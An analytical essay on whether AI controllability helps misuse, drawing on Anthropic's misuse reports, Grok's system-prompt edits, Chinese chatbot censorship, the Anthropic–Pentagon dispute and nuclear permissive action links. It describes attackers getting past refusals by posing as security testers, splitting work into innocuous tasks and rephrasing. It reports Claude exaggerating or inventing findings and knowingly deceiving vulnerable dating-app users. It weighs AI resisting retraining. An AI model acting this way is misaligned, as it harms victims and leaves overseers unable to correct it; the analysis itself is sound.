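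They put more hope in governance. Slower races, outside risk assessments, clearer liability for harm and identity checks on customers could each reduce the chance of a takeover by AI, by people or both. Even if such a measure works mainly against misuse, there is no clear reason to think it would make AI takeover more likely. Governance may also have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on who has access, what else they need and who is watching them, while a system that can already overpower humanity would by assumption be beyond society's control.

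Some policies reduce one danger but increase another. Publishing a model's weights lets more researchers study its safety but also lets more people misuse it, while keeping the weights secret leaves power with fewer people. Guest and colleagues want governments to stop malicious actors from using the large computing clusters needed to train powerful AI, but acknowledge that restricting access might also concentrate power. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models, so that no single owner decides what people can learn. In the models of AI races, though, adding competitors tended to make a catastrophic accident more likely.

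Laws also offer little protection when the malicious principal is the government. For that case, Ball and Hackemann recommend tests for censorship and political bias that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Users could learn from such tests what a model withholds and switch to another, if the government allows alternatives.

### Values that bind the principal

An AI could also refuse its own principal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. They add that few customers want an assistant that resists them, and that a system that can act on its own goals is more dangerous if those goals are wrong.

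Anthropic has tried a limited version of this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes its rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If the rule worked, coup leaders who replaced people with AI would still face some of the risk of refusal that they face with human subordinates.

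Whoever controls an AI system can turn it to new purposes if it lets people change its goals, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. If Claude accepts retraining, a corrupt leadership at Anthropic could first train it to stop refusing harmful orders and then give them. Resisting retraining would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from repairing Claude's values if they turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's compromise is that Claude may refuse to help with something but should not undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging attempts to retrain it.

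Whether it is safer to lock in an AI's values or leave them open to correction depends on which failure is more likely. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a company's leaders will try to abuse their AI, and a 10% chance that training has given it dangerous values that people would notice and correct if they could. If the two failures are equally harmful, locking in the AI's values adds more risk than it removes. If the two figures were reversed, locking them in would be safer. A company that overestimates how well it has taught its AI good values will be too willing to make those values permanent.

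Some people think values of this kind are a mistake even if the AI doesn't resist retraining. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* says several acquaintances prefer making models obey orders, which the commenter describes as OpenAI's approach. An AI that only carries out the day's instructions has less reason to subvert human oversight than one with long-term goals, which might conclude that the greater good requires it. Obedience would make AI takeover less likely, but it would leave the person giving the instructions unrestrained.

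Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that talk of a constitution may obscure who has the power to shape Claude's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, trains the model on it and can revise it, and no independent court enforces it. A promise that Claude will refuse Anthropic is therefore more credible if outsiders can test it. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and by people who steal the weights, as well as by users. Evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised in September 2026, would be better able to run such tests than people who can only talk to the finished chatbot.

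## Recorded misuse: attackers, owners and governments

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of people who used their models to do harm, and these can be used to check parts of the argument that controllable AI is easier to misuse. The techniques that make a model do what its operator wants could have helped these people, hindered them or made no difference, depending a good deal on who they were. Most attackers are customers the developer would like to stop, while owners and some governments can change the model or the rules it has to follow.

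### A hacking campaign that a model mostly ran

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems, and identified them as a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack.

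Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with hacking. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by giving Claude small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually detected them through monitoring because the activity went on for so long. It then banned their accounts as it found them, over about ten days.

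Claude's mistakes also hindered the hackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more truthful model would therefore have been more useful to them, as the claim about reliability and misuse predicts. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how many break-ins the mistakes prevented, and the targets' defences may explain most of the failures.

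An AI's reliability matters less when someone checks its work, because mistakes then mainly slow the attacker down. In the earlier example, an AI that got each step of a 20-step plan right 90% of the time usually failed. If someone checks every step and has the AI redo the ones it got wrong, the plan takes about 22 attempts instead of 20 and nearly always succeeds, provided that no mistake gives the plan away.

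By 2026 some attackers had automated the checking of their AI systems' work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal's system re-tested what its AI agents had found before adding it to a report. A French-speaking activist used agents to vet the findings of several AI models, and a Chinese-speaking group told its agents to provide evidence for the software flaws they reported. These are control techniques in the ordinary sense, because they get reliable work from an unreliable model. The attackers devised them themselves, so alignment researchers might not have slowed them much by withholding a method for making models more truthful.

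### What the attackers achieved

The French-speaking activist worked alone, using AI access stolen from paying customers, and broke into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, took mail from at least eight and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Hackers' most common use of AI is writing malware. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, 67.3% did this, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

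It is hard to say how much of this success came from control, because none of these cases separates a model's programming ability from its tendency to follow instructions. Hackers need both, but the first is a capability and the second is mostly a result of alignment training.

A dating fraud shows the effect of a model's obedience more clearly, because chatting on a dating app takes little skill and a less obedient model would have exposed the fraud. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude playing a person. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The company instructed the model never to admit that it was automated, and it stayed in character in practically every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, the model described the harm in its written reasoning, sometimes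 to users who were seriously ill or distressed, but continued the deception.

Control over the AI made little difference to most of the propaganda campaigns. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Claude followed the agency's instructions, but hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. The campaigns that reached real audiences mostly did so through state broadcasters with existing audiences.

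### Where refusals and monitoring stopped people

Anthropic's cases include several in which a safeguard got in the way, with very different results:

| What people wanted | What the safeguards did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Blocked every request connected with it | The platform they used sent blocked requests to other companies' models and was back on Claude within days of a ban |
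| Help with experiments on bird flu in mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Blocked many requests but not all | The group hid its purpose, split up the work and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| A "stability maintenance" report for Chinese security organs | Refused at first | The user rephrased the request and got advice that named ten citizens to bring under control |
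| Malware for use against Iranians | Refused nine of ten openly malicious requests | The user divided the project into tasks that looked like ordinary web development |
| A system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | Led to a ban that ended the design work | The finished system kept running on local models |

The safeguards worked best when a single request revealed its purpose and Anthropic had built a filter for that danger. The bird flu case is probably the best evidence that filters reduce harm, because the researcher worked with Claude for weeks and got little help. Safeguards did much worse when each request looked ordinary and only the whole project was alarming. Monitoring across conversations can catch such projects, but in Mali it came too late.

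An unreliable model can also fail its developer. Claude refused the Chinese user once before complying, and in a related case it complied over many sessions. More consistent refusals would have helped Anthropic, while more truthful findings would have helped the hackers. "Reliability" covers several properties, and improving one may help only one side.

In some of the biological cases, it isn't clear that anyone misused the model. One customer had Claude draft a complete application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one, and the filters didn't block the request. Anthropic doesn't accuse any of these scientists of intending harm. It concluded that it can't use filters to determine an expert's intent and should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

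Apart from one case of copying, none of the operations used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of models. That could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models worked, that attackers found cheaper models good enough, or that Anthropic missed other cases. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

When one model refuses a request, people can also try another. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so refusals by commercial chatbots protect the public mainly against uses that need a more capable model than those available to download.

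### Grok and the people who write its instructions

An owner can misuse a chatbot without getting around any safeguards. A chatbot reads hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before it answers, and anyone who can edit them can change the answers for every user at once. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had changed the instructions without authorisation and got around its review process.

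In July, after Musk had announced an improved version of Grok, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok had new instructions to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI apologised and said the faulty instructions had been in use for 16 hours.

Because Grok followed instructions, whoever made the first two changes did not have to retrain it and apparently needed no accomplices. But it followed these instructions clumsily, which made the changes easier to discover. In February, users could get the instructions by asking for them, and in May, some of Grok's answers included the claim that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. A model that could slant its answers only when the subject came up, without revealing why, might have gone on doing so for months. More precise control would therefore have made this kind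 of abuse much harder to detect.

The July episode was a failure of control, since xAI presumably didn't want its product to praise Hitler. It also shows the limits of internal checks. After the May incident, xAI began publishing the instructions and promised to review changes to them. Reviews can stop an employee who acts alone, but they do little to stop an owner who wants the change. Publishing the instructions is more useful in that case, but it doesn't reveal changes the company makes through training.

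### Official values in Chinese chatbots

China's government uses the law to shape what chatbots say. Since August 2023, its rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A 2024 technical standard adds tests with numerical thresholds. Developers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. They must also keep a list of at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Developers therefore can't comply by making the model refuse everything political, and they need good alignment techniques to achieve the fairly precise control that the government requires.

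The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the result by putting 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3% of the time. Part of the gap could come from training on Chinese websites, which the government already censors. But the Chinese models also withheld more than the American ones when the questions were in English, so their developers probably trained them to do this.

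A model can also give misleading answers. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre has an obvious interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with what Pan and Xu found independently.

The control is still crude in places. The security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote insecure code 19% of the time for neutral requests, and 27% of the time when the code was for an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental side effect of the political training. People outside China can also escape some of the restrictions, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's model that answers questions the original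 avoids.

Chinese security organs don't need a model trained on official values. Some of the users Anthropic banned told Claude to take "China's standpoint" or to play an analyst serving the Chinese state, and it wrote the reports they wanted, though it occasionally refused. Getting a model to serve a government this way takes less effort than imposing rules on a whole industry, and the developer can stop it only after noticing.

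### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US government disagreed openly about whose wishes Anthropic's model, Claude, should follow. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

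The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. It also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. It said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

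The Pentagon said it couldn't let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. In a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't both become part of military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. In its view, officials who answer to the public should make those decisions.

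Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the department applied the label. The department later also justified the label by saying it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

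Courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She noted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it ran on the department's systems, and that the department conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, insisted that the "supply chain risk" label still applied, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

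In a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington decided for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, a judge from that majority had called the model "a fundamental black box", while the judge who later dissented saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026),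 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case.

The dispute was about permission rather than recorded misuse, but it shows how little a developer's technical control can matter. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. Trained refusals can inconvenience a government. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Anthropic helped fix the problem when it found out.

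Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons also depends on Claude being unreliable. If Claude became reliable enough, that objection would disappear, and better control would have made a dangerous use acceptable to the only company in the dispute that had refused it. The objection to surveillance would remain and might become more pressing, because a more capable and obedient model could be used to watch more people.

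The appeals court's worry is closely related to the fear that a company could build a secret loyalty into a government's AI. Better methods of steering a model give its designer more influence over what it does for customers, and a customer that can't inspect the model has to take the designer's word for how it behaves. People who trust elected governments more than companies will see the restrictions as the danger, while those who fear surveillance will worry about removing them. Tests that let outsiders detect hidden behaviour would help in both cases.

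### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons posed a similar problem, because they too had to work only for the right people. In December 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons.

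The locks, known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They protect against anyone who has the weapon but not the code, such as a thief, a rogue officer or an ally that changes sides. They don't restrain a president who orders an attack. They also do little about accidents. In 1966, a bomber broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares, and the conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

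AI developers worry that safety measures will encourage wider use, and the history of the locks on nuclear weapons is consistent with that. The United States kept roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe around 1960 and about 7,300 by 1971. The congressmen had doubted that posting a sentry met the legal requirement for American custody, and the locks gave the government a good answer. Even if the locks caused the whole increase, they would still have reduced the danger of unauthorised use if they made each weapon at least 59% less likely to be misused. A working lock probably reduces that likelihood by far more. The locks weren't designed to prevent accidents, so the danger of accidents would have grown with the number of weapons.

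But the build-up began in the 1950s, before anyone had installed a lock, and NATO wanted the weapons because it feared the larger Soviet army. The number of American weapons in Europe also fell steeply after the Cold War, even though the locks had improved. The locks seem to have made wide deployment easier to justify, but it is hard to show that they caused much of it.

Some in the military disliked the locks because they could prevent a weapon from working when the president wanted to use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using such a code. If Blair was right, political leaders trusted a safeguard that the people in charge of the missiles had disabled. An AI company's managers could likewise trust a monitoring system that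 their engineers had disabled because they found it too slow.

### Sharing the locks with rivals

American officials saw early on that they would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea of such locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviets to adopt them. Locks on an enemy's weapons reduce the chance of a war that no government wanted, though they don't stop an attack that the enemy's government has ordered.

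Later locks were harder to share. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that a description was enough to share the simple early locks, but that later ones required engineers to work together and reveal sensitive details. American and Russian laboratories managed this in the 1990s because they had built up some trust, but the United States and China did not.

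In 2007, The New York Times reported that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but had decided against sharing the locks. Officials worried that sharing them would break laws against helping other countries with nuclear weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Harold Agnew, a former head of the Los Alamos laboratory who had helped get the first locks adopted, thought the United States should offer them to every country with the bomb.

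Risk compensation is another argument against sharing locks. At the time, Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads separately from its missiles, which is an effective safeguard against unauthorised use. A government with good locks might feel safe enough to abandon that practice and keep assembled weapons in the field. Locks are a clear improvement for a country that already keeps its weapons ready to fire, but they may not be for one that gives up separate storage because of them.

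Some AI safety techniques are easier to share than others. A training method such as Constitutional AI can spread through a published paper, much as the first locks spread through a speech. Monitoring and filters depend more on the details of a particular system, so sharing them may require revealing secrets.

Sharing alignment techniques is less attractive than sharing nuclear locks was, because the techniques make AI more useful as well as safer, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A rival that receives them gets a better product. If its government requires chatbots to refuse certain political questions, the techniques also make that censorship more effective.

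On the other hand, rivals are already getting some of the capabilities without the safeguards. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has disrupted further campaigns in which seven Chinese AI developers collected Claude's answers without permission to train their own models. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one of them, Alibaba. Claude's protections against misuse don't carry over to models trained this way. If a rival will have the capabilities anyway, there is a stronger case for giving it the filters that stop customers from building weapons, since the filters do little to make its product more powerful.

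### What nobody reports

Almost everything known about the attackers comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases and says they are not typical. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced that he was resigning over safety. A company in that position has reason to show that it catches attackers and to leave out the cases that would embarrass it most, although Anthropic did admit to several failures.

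Outsiders can check only some of the claims. Critics of the November 2025 report complained that it contained no technical evidence other investigators could use to examine the attack. The 2026 report lists such evidence for many of its cases, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic for what the users asked and how Claude replied. Anthropic often can't see what happened after its customers left, so it doesn't know whether most of the testimony, target lists and software they produced had any effect.

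Harms that safeguards prevent are even harder to count. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests for help with malware, but 900 come from curious people who would have done nothing, and 90 of the others come from people who get help from another model. The filter has stopped ten attackers. It may also have discouraged people who never sent a request, and they don't appear in any record. The number of blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a company has prevented. So is the number of banned accounts, because many people open new ones.

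The record is probably least complete for misuse by owners and governments. AI companies investigate their customers and publish what they find, but no company publishes similar reports about its own managers. The changes to Grok came to light because it posts in public and behaved strangely. If a government ran an obedient model on its own computers, only the people giving the orders could report the misuse.
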